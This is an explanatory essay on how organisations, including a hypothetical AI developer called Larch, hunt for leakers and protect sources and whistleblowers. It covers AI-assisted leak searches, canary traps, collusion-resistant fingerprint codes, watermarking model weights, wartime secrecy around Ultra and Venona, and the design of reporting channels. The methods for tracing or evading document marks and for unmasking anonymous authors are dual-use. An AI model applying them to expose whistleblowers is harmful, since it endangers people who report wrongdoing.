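Much of this work involves searching documents and comparing lists, which a language model can do quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security staff use one to find leakers. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, they give the text to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and to employees' emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It looks for files and channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources of the leak.

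The account comes from a single report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool.

If the description is accurate, the tool could save investigators a lot of time at the start. A person who reads an article about Larch might remember two documents that contain the same facts, while a search of every file and message might find thirty. The tool could also compare several leaks in minutes. But it would find only what people had written down, so it would miss a colleague who heard about Larch's method over lunch. Someone who had discussed the subject at length on Slack, perhaps to report a danger, would be much easier to find than someone who had said nothing. Investigators would also need to avoid trusting the results too much, as the FBI did with a process it thought was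 scientific.

OpenAI's *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (2023) told staff that the company collected their work emails, records of their use of its systems, and data on their access to its buildings, and that it could use this information in workplace investigations. It also said that OpenAI did not use personal information for automated decision-making. A tool that only suggests names might be compatible with that promise, as long as the people who receive the names investigate properly before making a decision.

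## How can marked copies identify a leaker?

Marked copies let a company distinguish between people who all saw the same document, which it can't do by comparing access lists. The company has to record who received which copy. The copies can differ in false facts, in small changes to the wording or spacing of a true document, or in marks hidden in a file, image or printout. The company usually has to mark the copies before the leak, so the method works best against someone who keeps leaking.

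### Different facts for different suspects

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, called the canary trap a barium meal, after the drink that makes a patient's gut visible on an X-ray. The novelist Tom Clancy coined "canary trap" in 1987, but intelligence agencies had used the method for years.

Suppose Larch has narrowed its search to six people. It gives each of them a different false date for the next training run, and a news site reports one of the six dates. Even if the reporter rewrote every sentence the source supplied, which would remove any marks in the wording, the date still identifies the person who received it.

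They also mislead people. At least five of the six now have the wrong date and may plan their work around it. If two of them mention it over lunch, the whole team will soon know that the company lied to test them. A planted fact should therefore be interesting enough to print but harmless to anyone who believes it, and few facts are both. A false test result would interest a reporter, but a safety tester might rely on it. Larch could avoid lying by telling each suspect a different true thing, if it has six that it can afford to lose. (RAND places canary traps at the fourth of its five security levels.)

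Reporters can protect a source by confirming new information with a second person before they publish. The Intercept (2022) recommends this but warns that the second person may mention the question to someone else at the organisation, which could expose the original source.

### The planted stories in Vardy v Rooney

*Vardy v Rooney* (Steyn, 2022), an English libel judgment, describes such a test in unusual detail. Coleen Rooney and Rebekah Vardy are media personalities married to former England footballers. Material from Rooney's private Instagram account, which had more than 300 followers, kept appearing in the tabloid *The Sun*, and Rooney suspected Vardy. In April 2019 Rooney hid her posts from every follower except Vardy's account. She needed three attempts, because the app showed that a second person had seen each of the first two posts. She then posted, falsely, that she was looking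 into choosing the sex of her next baby. *The Sun* published the story four months later.

From mid-August, Rooney repeated the test for eight weeks with more than 50 posts, some mundane and some invented. *The Sun* published the content of only one, an invented story about a flood in the basement of her new house. Because so few posts reached print, the fact that a particular post wasn't published does little to clear a suspect.

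In October, Rooney publicly named three stories that she thought had come from Vardy's account, but she later conceded that Vardy was not the source of one of them. For that story, Rooney had posted a hint about an Australian reality show, and three days later *The Sun* reported that she planned to return to television. The article didn't mention the Australian show, and its author gave unchallenged evidence that Vardy was not his source. A tabloid might well write about Rooney's television career anyway, so a match on that subject was weak evidence. A match on a flood in her basement was stronger evidence because a tabloid was far less likely to report that by chance.

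Rooney told nobody about the plan, which caused problems. Her public relations adviser, unaware of it, assured a *Sun* journalist that there was no chance the baby story was true. The paper ran it anyway because it had a screenshot. Rooney also let two other followers see a post for a day, because they were going to a barbecue at Vardy's house and might have discovered there that Rooney had blocked them. Vardy and her agent, Caroline Watt, nevertheless suspected a test. In August Vardy told Watt she was certain the posts were meant to show who gave them to the paper, but the flood story still reached *The Sun* in October.

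The test could show only that the stories had come through Vardy's account, which Watt also used. Vardy denied leaking anything and said that if Watt had done so, it was without her knowledge. Steyn relied on the pair's private messages to find that Watt had probably passed the stories on with Vardy's knowledge and approval. Larch would not normally have such messages. Rooney's public accusation named "Rebekah Vardy's account", but an earlier ruling had held that readers would take this to mean Vardy herself.

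Rooney won because the judge found the accusation substantially true. Her alternative defence, that she had published in the public interest, failed because she had not given Vardy a chance to respond first. An employer should give the employee that chance before it acts on a match, because the employee may know who else had the copy.

### Eight small differences

A company can also vary how each copy states the same facts. One copy might have "but" where another has "however", or "12%" where another has "12 per cent". Each place with two possible versions doubles the number of distinct copies, so eight places give 2⁸ = 256. That is enough for the 200 people who attended Larch's meeting, while seven places would give only 128.

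If a reporter publishes the whole document, all eight marks appear and only one copy matches. A short quotation contains fewer marks, so more copies may match it.

| Marks in the quotation | Matching copies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 2 | about 50 |
| 3 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 6 |
| 7 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

Clancy's hero deals with this by writing lurid summary paragraphs that reporters will want to quote. Each paragraph has six versions, and there are 96 copies of the document. He claims that quotations from two or three paragraphs identify the copy. Two paragraphs allow only 36 combinations, so on average between two and three copies would match. Three allow 216, which is enough to give every copy a different combination.

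Small changes by an editor are more dangerous than short quotations. If a newspaper's house style turns "12%" into "12 per cent", it changes one of the eight marks. Larch is using 200 of its 256 patterns, so there is about a 78% chance that the altered text matches an innocent colleague's copy. Larch can prevent this by adding a ninth mark, set so that every copy has an even number of changes from the original. Any single alteration then produces a pattern that nobody received. With twelve marks, Larch can choose patterns that differ from one another in at least three places, which lets it identify and correct a single altered mark.

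Retyping a document removes unusual spacing, fonts and lookalike characters. Changes in wording survive retyping but not paraphrasing, which is why Larch's first marked copies didn't help. A language model could reword a memo 200 ways in minutes, but the leaker could just as easily use a model to paraphrase their copy.

### Musk's account of the Tesla emails

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says he once caught a leaker by varying the spacing in emails. In 2008 the blog Valleywag published a letter from a "Tesla insider" who said the carmaker had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later an employee apologised for writing it. When a Twitter user asked Musk in October 2022 how he had caught the leaker, he replied, according to NDTV, that Tesla had sent everyone seemingly identical emails, each "coded with either one or two spaces between sentences".

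This is Musk's claim, and other accounts contradict it. The Intercept notes that Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography says Musk retyped the letter, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a document of similar size. *The Sunday Times* and the website Gawker instead reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout found near a copier. Musk also doesn't explain how a code in Tesla's emails could identify the author of a letter the employee wrote. The code would not have appeared in the letter, so it could have identified the author only if the same person had also leaked one of the emails.

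The scheme is workable. The Intercept calculates that a nine-sentence email could have 512 versions, more than enough for Tesla's staff of under 400. But this counts the space after the last sentence, which a reader can't see and copying might easily remove. The eight gaps between sentences give only 256 versions, so Tesla might have needed a tenth sentence.

A company could send each employee a different version of an email through a group address by leaving only one person in the group for each sending. Staff may assume that everyone in the group received the same text.

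According to a 2009 Gawker report, Musk also tried varying the wording of an email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company, so staff could compare their copies with his or leak his instead. If his version had reached the press, its wording would have pointed to him, even though any employee could have leaked it.

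### Dots and apostrophes

Many colour laser printers mark every page with tiny yellow dots that record the printer and the date and time of printing. Xerox and Canon developed the dots in the mid-1980s, when people feared that colour copiers would make counterfeiting easy, and the public learned about them only in 2004. An employer doesn't have to set anything up, but it needs printer records, like those in the Winner investigation, to identify who printed the page. Even then, someone else may have taken the page from the tray. A reporter who publishes a colour scan may publish the dots with it, but can avoid this by retyping the text.

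Film distributors have used dots too. They put a different pattern into several frames of each print so that they could trace a pirated copy to the cinema that had shown it. The dots did not identify the person who had recorded the film there.

The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its lyrics, so it marked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red-handed" in Morse code. The same pattern then appeared in Google's search results. The match was strong evidence that the text had come from Genius, but it could not show whether Google or a supplier had copied it.

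### Recipients who compare copies

All these marks become much weaker if recipients compare their copies. Suppose two of the 200 people with Larch's memo do this. With eight marks, they will find four differences on average. They can choose either version at each of these places, which allows 16 different memos, including their own two. Of the other 14, about 11 match the copies of innocent colleagues. If the two choose at random, the leaked memo has about a two-in-three chance of pointing to an innocent colleague.

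They can't see the other four marks, because their copies agree there. Larch could use only those four, which would leave about 12 candidates. If three people compare copies, only about two marks stay hidden and about 50 candidates remain. But Larch doesn't know how many people compared copies, or which marks they changed.

A leaker who asks a colleague to compare copies risks being reported. A system administrator who can open several people's mailboxes can compare the copies without help.

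### Codes that survive comparison

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to assign marks so that a distributor can trace a copy even when several people combine their own copies to make it. They had software, documents, music and video in mind. Their method relies on the marking assumption that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ.

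*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example with four recipients and nine marks in three blocks. Each mark has two versions, written as 0 and 1.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| C | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| D | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The company scatters the nine marks through the document in a secret order. Only A's copy has any 1s in block 1, so a 1 there shows that A took part. To test B, the company compares blocks 1 and 2. Every copy except B's has the same digits in both blocks, so colluders without B's copy can't tell which marks belong to which block, and their changes should be spread about equally between them. If block 2 contains many more 1s than block 1, B probably took part.

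Blocks of three marks are too short to identify a leaker reliably. Suppose the leaked copy has the marks 001-011-111. The 2022 paper uses a simpler rule, which identifies B as a leaker because block 2 is the first with a majority of 1s. But under the marking assumption, the 1 in block 1 must have come from A. A and D could have produced the whole pattern without B, since their copies differ at every mark. Longer blocks, and a rule that requires a clear difference between neighbouring blocks, make such mistakes rare.

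The length of Boneh and Shaw's full code grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) presents a much shorter code, whose length grows with the square of that number. For each mark, the company picks a random probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. After a leak, for each mark where the leaked copy has a 1, the company adds √((1 − p)/p) to the score of each recipient who also has a 1 there and subtracts √(p/(1 − p)) from the score of everyone else.

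If p is 0.1, for example, a matching 1 adds 3 points and a 0 subtracts a third of a point. Sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy is therefore much more suspicious than sharing a common one. An innocent person's gains and losses cancel out to zero on average. The colluders' scores tend to rise because, under the marking assumption, every 1 in the leaked copy came from at least one of them.

To withstand c colluders with a probability ε of accusing a given innocent person, Tardos's original code needs this many marks:

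m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and ε = 0.001, ln(1,000) is about 6.9, which rounds up to 7, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 7 = 6,300 marks. The company accuses anyone who scores more than 20c⌈ln(1/ε)⌉, which is 420 here. An innocent person's score has a standard deviation of at most about 79, so 420 is more than five standard deviations above the average for innocent people.

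Tardos's proof does not cover the figure of 6,300 marks. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues point out in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that the proof applies only to codes built to resist seven or more colluders. A code for seven would also cover three, but it would need 34,300 marks. Also, ε is the risk of accusing one particular innocent person, so with 197 innocent recipients, the chance of accusing at least one could be almost 20%. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) gives a version of the formula that includes the number of recipients. For 200 people and an overall risk of 0.1%, it requires about 11,000 marks.

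Later work made the codes shorter. Blayer and Tassa cut the length by a factor of about four in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, and Škorić and colleagues cut it by a factor of about five under typical conditions. Part of the saving comes from accepting a greater risk of catching nobody. A film distributor can accept that risk because it can gather evidence over many films, but Larch may see only one leak. Nuida (2010) designed a code for groups of up to three in *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates*.

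### Where thousands of marks fit

Even if the fivefold saving applied to three colluders, the code would need about 1,260 marks, more than twice the number of words in a 500-word memo. Video has more room, but a typical system can reliably recover only about seven marks per minute, so 6,300 marks would take 15 hours of video and 1,260 would take three. A large dataset is easier to mark, because Larch could alter the last digit of a few thousand entries in a table of a million numbers without harming most uses of the data.

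The guarantees still depend on the marking assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a film, because pirates want to keep the picture intact and can't see where the marks are. It fails for text, because a leaker can rewrite a sentence without knowing whether it contains a mark. A leaker can also destroy marks in a dataset without finding them, by rounding every number.

A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and tiny changes to some of them should barely affect how the model behaves, so the weights have room for a very large number of marks. Larch could therefore give each partner that runs its model a slightly different file. A thief could remove simple marks by rounding the weights or training the model further, so Larch would need marks that survive both. It would also need the stolen file to read them, and a rival that runs the model on its own servers has no reason to release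 that file.

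## How do intelligence services use information without exposing its source?

Acting on a secret can reveal that one knows it. Suppose an engineer at Larch warns the security team in confidence that a colleague plans to take the Heron document home that evening. If the guards search only that colleague's bag, he will wonder who knew about his plan, and if he told only one friend, he will know who reported him. Intelligence services have the same problem. An enemy who suffers a series of unlikely setbacks will look for explanations, and if very few fit, he will soon find the right one.

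Larch can protect the engineer in several ways. It can instruct the guards without naming her, tell as few people as possible about the warning, and leave out details that only she could have supplied. It can search everyone who leaves that evening, so that the colleague has another explanation for being searched. Or it can let him leave with the document, to protect a source who may warn it again.

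### The second copy of the Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would give Mexico money and help to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted the telegram and read most of it. Britain wanted the United States in the war, but publishing the telegram could show Germany that Britain was reading its codes. It could also show the Americans that Britain was intercepting their diplomatic messages, because Germany had sent the telegram through the US embassy in Berlin.

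*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an NSA journal, explains how Admiral William Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, solved both problems. The telegram had gone from Berlin to the German embassy in Washington in code 0075. The German embassy in Mexico did not have that code, so on 19 January the Washington embassy forwarded the message in an older one, 13040. Hall obtained a copy of this version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office, by bribery, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*.

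The second copy had a new date and heading, so anyone who compared the texts would think the leak had happened after the message reached Washington. Room 40 had also worked out most of the older code, so it could fill the gaps in its translation, and Britain was willing to lose that code.

Hall still waited, locking all the copies in his desk (BBC, *Why was the Zimmermann Telegram so important?*), while Britain hoped that German submarine attacks would bring America into the war anyway. But President Wilson only broke off relations with Germany, so on 22 February Britain gave the telegram to the American ambassador and said that it came from Mexico. The US government then got the coded message from Western Union's Washington office, and an American official deciphered it in London with a British key. Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. Newspapers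 had the story by 1 March, Zimmermann admitted writing the telegram, and America declared war in April.

A German inquiry that month concluded, as Hall must have hoped, that the Americans had more likely got the telegram from a traitor than decoded it. It argued that if they could read code 0075, they would have published the telegram with its original date of 16 January. If they had only partly broken 13040, the published text would have had gaps, but it even included "Arizona", which took four code groups. And if they had the whole codebook, they would have printed the serial number to prove that the telegram was genuine.

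Twelve officials at the Washington embassy could open the cabinet that held the deciphered telegram. The inquiry found no evidence against any of them and reported that their superiors vouched for them, but it had still made them suspects in a leak that none of them had caused. A false explanation for a leak often requires casting blame on an innocent person, which matters a good deal if the suspects are a company's own employees.

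Britain departed from its normal practice when it used the Zimmermann telegram. According to the UK Government's *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), Britain generally considered keeping its sources secret during the First World War more important than using what they supplied. Few messages were likely to win it an ally as powerful as the United States.

### Who could see Ultra

In the Second World War, Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German messages enciphered on Enigma machines. "Ultra" was the name for intelligence from Enigma and other high-grade ciphers.

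At first Britain disguised the decrypts as reports from secret agents. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described the results in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a report for USCIB, the board that oversaw American codebreaking. Some readers knew the real source and used the reports properly. Others guessed it, but nobody could make them follow the rules because officially they did not know. The least imaginative readers threw the reports away, thinking they came from "untrustworthy scoundrels". Britain had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943.

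Under rules that took effect in April 1944, Ultra did not normally go below the headquarters of an army, a force of many thousands of soldiers. Even there, only the commander and a few senior staff could see it. Each of them signed a form accepting the rules and lost access on leaving the post. Anyone who knew much about Ultra was supposed to avoid later jobs that risked capture.

Special liaison units delivered the messages. MI6 officer Frederick Winterbotham set up the units, according to Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021). They held the ciphers, kept lists of recipients, and recovered and destroyed old messages. They answered to the head of the codebreaking organisation, so a general could not simply order them to give a message to someone else.

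American headquarters in Europe also had 28 representatives, most of them lawyers in civilian life, who explained Ultra to commanders and watched how they used it. According to a postwar Army study from NSA records, the representatives found it easier to enforce the rules on senior officers because they themselves were only on loan to the headquarters. Their hardest job was to stop commanders from acting on Ultra without a cover story, a temptation the study describes as "well-nigh irresistible at times".

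### Explaining an attack

Under the rules for using Ultra, a brief tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. Before attacking a specific target revealed by Ultra, commanders had to send a reconnaissance flight or patrol, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Orders to units outside the secret could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, in case the Germans captured the orders.

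One morning Ultra revealed that German vehicles had gathered in woods near Marburg. The air command sent a pilot to look at the area, and he reported what he saw. Fighter-bombers then attacked, and their crews claimed more than 400 vehicles. The pilot did not need to know why he was sent there, and the Germans could attribute the attack to his flight.

Some cover measures did more harm. In March 1945 the Allies learned from a decrypt that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for Germany's western front. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours, and bombed at least two similar targets nearby so that its choice of targets would look less precise. People at those other sites were attacked partly to protect a cipher secret.

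Sometimes normal operations were enough to hide the source. When Allied aircraft were already attacking villages behind the front every day, commanders could add one more village, where a German division was assembling, to the next target list. In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave its ships German submarine positions presented as estimates from radio direction-finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal. USCIB claims that the Germans concluded that the Allies had new long-range detection equipment.

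Much of Ultra's value came from helping staff to judge other reports. During the Normandy campaign, a captured pilot said that his unit was based near Essay. An intelligence officer who had never heard of Essay recommended bombing the airfield at Lessay instead. The Ultra representative knew from decrypts that Essay was in use and that Lessay was ploughed up. He had the raid cancelled and sent aircraft to photograph the area the pilot had described. They found three airfields, including one that had not yet appeared in Ultra decrypts. Correcting a mistake in this way revealed almost nothing about the source, because the prisoner's statement and the photographs could explain everything the Allies did next.

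People who don't know where intelligence came from can't judge how far to trust it. The French First Army fought under American command without access to Ultra, and its officers protested for about six months that American estimates of German forces were far too low before they began to trust the figures. In a more serious case, a congressional committee on Pearl Harbor found that officials had guarded the secret of America's success against Japanese codes so closely that many policymakers never saw the most relevant intelligence. The committee thought that paraphrasing the messages would have protected the source well enough.

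### The Coventry story

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers devastated Coventry and killed more than 500 people. According to a popular story, Churchill knew about the raid from Enigma and let it happen to protect the source. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to books by Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

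The three books disagree on basic points. Winterbotham writes that he telephoned Downing Street with the target a few hours before the raid. Cave Brown writes that Churchill knew two days ahead, and Stevenson attributes the news to a different man, as the International Churchill Society points out.

Historians generally reject the story. Enigma decrypts revealed on 12 November that a large raid was coming, but not its target. The radio beams that guided German bombers did not point to Coventry until the day of the raid, and the International Churchill Society (2013) says that Britain then took every available countermeasure. A hundred British fighters were in the air that night, and Coventry had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London. According to Historic Coventry, R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence, denied that any decrypt had hinted at Coventry. Churchill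 expected an attack on London.

The playwright Alan Pollock disagrees, citing an RAF report about what the authorities knew by three o'clock that afternoon, according to BBC's *The Coventry Blitz 'conspiracy'*. Even if he is right about the time, a few hours' notice from the beams would not support the usual story about protecting Enigma. Britain was already jamming German navigation beams, so they would have been an obvious explanation for a warning based on them.

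### Cairncross and the long silence

The Ultra rules protected the source from careless generals but did little to stop disloyal staff at Bletchley Park. John Cairncross worked there in 1942 and 1943 and gave decrypts to the Soviet Union, including some about German preparations for the battle of Kursk. He had legitimate access to the material and carried it out of the building.

Britain was also sending Moscow intelligence from decrypts, with the source disguised. Soviet leaders distrusted British warnings, and a decrypt from their own agent was presumably more convincing than a summary with no stated source. Historians disagree about how much Cairncross's material affected the battle. Germany never found out, because the Soviet Union had as much reason as Britain to keep the secret. But Britain could no longer hide the strength of its codebreaking from a future rival.

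Thousands of former Bletchley Park staff kept quiet about Ultra until the 1970s, when the British public learned about it. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* appeared in 1974, and Macfilos quotes a man who declined to review it because he thought it sounded like "sensationalist nonsense".

After the Second World War, Britain had a reason to keep quiet about breaking Enigma, because other countries still used similar cipher machines and might have changed them if they had found out. Britain had been more open about its earlier codebreaking. Churchill revealed in 1923 that Britain had used captured German naval codebooks, and the German navy adopted Enigma three years later. In 1927 Alfred Ewing, the first head of Room 40, described its work in a lecture that a talk released by NSA calls the first detailed statement. The case for secrecy about Enigma was much weaker by 1970 than in 1946, and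 by then the silence mainly kept historians from understanding the war.

### Venona

Venona was an American project, begun in 1943, to read telegrams between Moscow and its officials abroad. Soviet clerks hid each coded message by adding random numbers from a page meant to be used only once. This method is unbreakable when used properly, but Soviet printers had duplicated thousands of pages. When two messages used the same page, analysts could subtract one from the other to cancel the random numbers, then slowly work out the two coded texts from the difference between them.

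The Venona telegrams called agents by cover names. Investigators had to match details such as journeys and jobs to real people, and then find evidence they could use openly. They used the telegrams to identify two Los Alamos spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs gave prosecutors the evidence they needed by confessing. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951 and was never charged.

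The FBI considered using Venona decrypts in court, but secrecy was not the only obstacle. A 1956 memo warned that judges might reject the decrypts as hearsay, that many were incomplete, and that defence lawyers could demand to see the messages nobody had been able to read.

By then the Soviet Union had known about Venona for years. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the American codebreakers, had told Moscow that they were making progress. The Soviet Union changed many of its ciphers in 1948. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside MI6, became MI6's representative in Washington in 1949 and saw decrypts as part of his job. He learned that investigators were closing in on Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also a Soviet agent, and Maclean fled to Moscow in May 1951.

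New ciphers could not protect telegrams that the Americans had already collected, so analysts kept reading those telegrams until 1980. Secrecy still had some value, because Soviet intelligence did not know exactly which messages the analysts read after Philby left Washington. Suspects who had not been warned might still talk, and other countries learned nothing about the technique.

The US government did not publish the Venona decrypts until 1995. While some of the best evidence remained secret, Americans argued for decades about who had spied. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired the US commission on government secrecy, complained that Moscow had known about Venona when the American public, and apparently President Truman, had not. Some historians think Truman knew about it in general terms.

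### Permission and tearlines

Intelligence services restrict who can pass information on. Under a 2009 American executive order, an agency may generally share another agency's classified information with people cleared to see it, unless the agency that produced it requires prior permission, a restriction called originator control. In 1941, Britain and the United States similarly agreed that neither would decide on its own to give communications intelligence to a third country.

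The originator knows best what could expose its source, but it bears the loss if the source disappears and gains little if another agency prevents an attack. So it will probably refuse to share information too often. The 9/11 Commission made the same complaint about need-to-know rules in general.

A tearline reduces the number of requests. A 2012 directive for the American intelligence agencies describes it as, in effect, a sanitised summary inside the report, with fewer restrictions so that more people can receive it. The restricted part of Larch's report might say that an engineer heard her colleague describe his plan at lunch on Tuesday. The shareable part would say only that someone may try to remove Heron documents this week. It should not mention that he plans to hide them in a gym bag, because he told only her and that detail would identify her.

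### How much each use gives away

Suppose a navy thinks the odds are 100 to 1 against anyone having broken its cipher, and its convoys normally have a 10% chance of being caught at sea. If an enemy who had broken the cipher would catch every convoy, each loss is ten times as likely with a broken cipher as with an intact one. Each loss should therefore multiply the navy's odds of a broken cipher by ten. After two losses in a row the odds are even, and after three they are 10 to 1 in favour.

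If the codebreakers act on only one convoy in five and leave the others to chance, the navy loses 28% of its convoys. Even if the navy guesses that one-in-five rate, each loss multiplies the odds that its code has been broken by only 2.8, and each safe arrival multiplies them by 0.8.

| Share of convoys acted on | Average number of convoys before the odds are even | Number acted on by then |
|---|---|---|
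| All | 2 | 2 |
| Half | about 7 | about 4 |
| One in five | about 36 | about 7 |
| One in ten | about 126 | about 13 |

If the codebreakers act on the source sparingly, they can use it more times, but they have to let many convoys through. They would do best to save it for the most valuable cargoes. The navy may also investigate long before its cipher is as likely as not to be compromised, or ignore the evidence because it trusts the cipher.

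Sending a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking it helps hide the codebreaking only if such planes are a common sight. If planes normally fly over one convoy in ten but appear before every loss, their appearances become suspicious. The codebreakers therefore also need to send some planes over empty sea and over convoys they don't intend to attack.

Acting on intelligence is worth the risk if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the added chance of losing the source multiplied by the value of what it would still supply. If an attack is worth 10 units, the source's future reports are worth 500, and the attack adds a 3% chance of losing them, the expected loss is 15 and the attack is a mistake. A cover that cuts the added risk to 1% reduces the expected loss to 5, which makes the attack worthwhile. The expected loss also shrinks as a source nears the end of its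 useful life. When the Ninth Air Force bombed the ammunition factories, Germany was about two months from surrender, so there was less future intelligence to lose. The KGB took a bigger risk when it quickly arrested one after another of the agents Ames had betrayed, which alerted the CIA that something was wrong.

Larch can prepare cover before it receives any warning by having guards search everyone's bags often. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that his friend has reported him. A search on the evening he planned to take the document should raise his suspicion to about 50% if guards already search on one evening in 100, but only to about 5% if they already search on one evening in five.

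## How are people who report wrongdoing protected when an employer hunts for leaks?

A reporting channel can protect people who report wrongdoing by hiding their names from anyone who might punish them, and the law can make the punishment illegal. Both protections are weakest during a leak hunt. Records that show who contacted a journalist also show who contacted a regulator, and American law protects a disclosure only if it goes to certain recipients and concerns certain kinds of danger.

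After exposing the engineer who had gone to a regulator, Larch decides to set up its own reporting channel. Staff can use it anonymously, or confidentially, which means an ethics officer knows who they are.

### Building a reporting channel

An employee who chooses the confidential route meets the ethics officer away from her team. The officer asks what she saw, who else knows about it and whom she has already told. An employee who prefers to stay anonymous fills in a form on a website run by an outside firm. She gets a case number and a password for a mailbox where investigators can leave questions. She should use her own phone and connection, because Larch's laptops record which sites staff visit. A document she attaches may still identify her, because her copy could be marked and the access log may show that she opened it that morning. Larch therefore asks staff to describe documents rather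 than attach them, and the outside firm retypes any that they do attach.

The ethics officer then splits a confidential report into two files, connected only by a case number. One holds the employee's name, job and contact details, and the other holds the allegation, reworded. Investigators see the second file. An anonymous report has no identity file, but the website may have recorded the employee's internet address. Larch's contract therefore requires the firm to delete such records and never to hand them over.

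A report of wrongdoing should be investigated by someone with no stake in the findings. That rules out the project's lead and the security team, which may be looking for the same employee over a leak. If the employee has accused the chief executive, the case goes to an independent director, who hires an outside law firm. Investigators can question a confidential source through the ethics officer, who also knows whether her job would have let her see what she describes. If the source is anonymous, investigators depend on her checking the mailbox for their questions, and the inquiry may stall if she stops.

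When a leak hunt leads security to suspect an employee who has reported wrongdoing, the ethics officer can't ask them to leave her alone without revealing that she made a report. Larch therefore has an outside lawyer remove any contact with a regulator, a lawyer or the ethics office from every suspect's contact records before security sees them. Security can't tell whose records the lawyer shortened. If Larch had done this after its first leak, the security team would never have seen the engineer's calls to the regulator.

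An employee who reports wrongdoing and hears nothing back will probably assume that nobody is investigating. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI developers, requires the largest ones to send a monthly update to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires that reports be acknowledged within seven days and that feedback follow within three months of the acknowledgement.

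Finally, the system records everyone who opens either file, and a director from outside management reviews the record each month. This won't stop a determined executive from looking up a name, but it leaves evidence that the employee could use in court.

Staff may not expect that reporting anonymously can make it harder to win a retaliation claim. An employee generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had made the report, which may be difficult to prove if she hid her identity well.

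### A detail that three people know

Removing a name from a report often does little to hide its author. Suppose forty people know Larch's method, and an anonymous report describes a test that failed on 21 May. Nine people attended the review of that test. The report adds that the test also failed the night before, which only the three people who ran it knew. One of the three invented the method and another has been on leave since 22 May. Anyone who knows the team can name the author.

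Larch could have prevented this by counting how many people knew each detail before passing it on. If fewer than, say, ten people knew a detail, the ethics officer would make it vaguer or ask the employee's permission to keep it. Investigators could then request every test result since January instead of only the one from 21 May. Like the cover flights that hid Ultra, this conceals the source, but it takes longer. The EU directive's duty of confidentiality covers such details because it applies to any information from which someone could deduce the employee's identity, directly or indirectly.

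Some allegations can't be made vague enough to hide their source. If a manager privately told one engineer to delete a result, he will know she reported him as soon as anyone asks about it. The ethics officer should warn her of this before she decides whether to report it. Earlier conversations can also expose people. If an employee argues with her manager about a danger in April and reports it anonymously in May, he will suspect her first.

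Writing style is another clue, and language models have made it easier to use. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether people and models could identify the author of an anonymised scientific paper when the possible authors all worked in closely related areas. Human researchers named the right author 11% of the time, and language models did so 42% of the time under the same conditions. An employer that acted on a model's guess alone would therefore probably punish an innocent person. But an employer would also have other evidence, which could narrow the list of possible authors. Suppose everyone on the list is equally likely to have written a report until its style is considered, and the style makes one engineer ten times as likely as each of the others. The chance that she wrote it is about 20% if there are forty people on the list, and 83% if there are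 only the three who ran the test.

Academics publish a lot of text for a model to compare, which may have helped in that study. Most engineers publish far less, but their employers have years of their emails and chat messages.

The same technology can help disguise an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that combines measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning to identify who wrote a news article. They then used the system's reasoning to guide a rewrite, which made authors harder to identify and kept the meaning. An outside firm could rewrite every report that Larch receives in this way. An AI company employee who rewrites her own report should avoid her employer's models, because the company may log her request. A rewrite also won't protect her if the text still mentions a failure that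 only three people knew about.

### Barclays, Hewlett-Packard and Facebook

Formal protection does little to help people who report wrongdoing if a chief executive can order security staff to ignore it. In June 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters about a recently hired senior executive. One also criticised the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had worked with the new hire before. Staley considered the letters an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security team to find the author. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. A month later he asked again, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. Security staff got help from an American law-enforcement agency but never identified the author.

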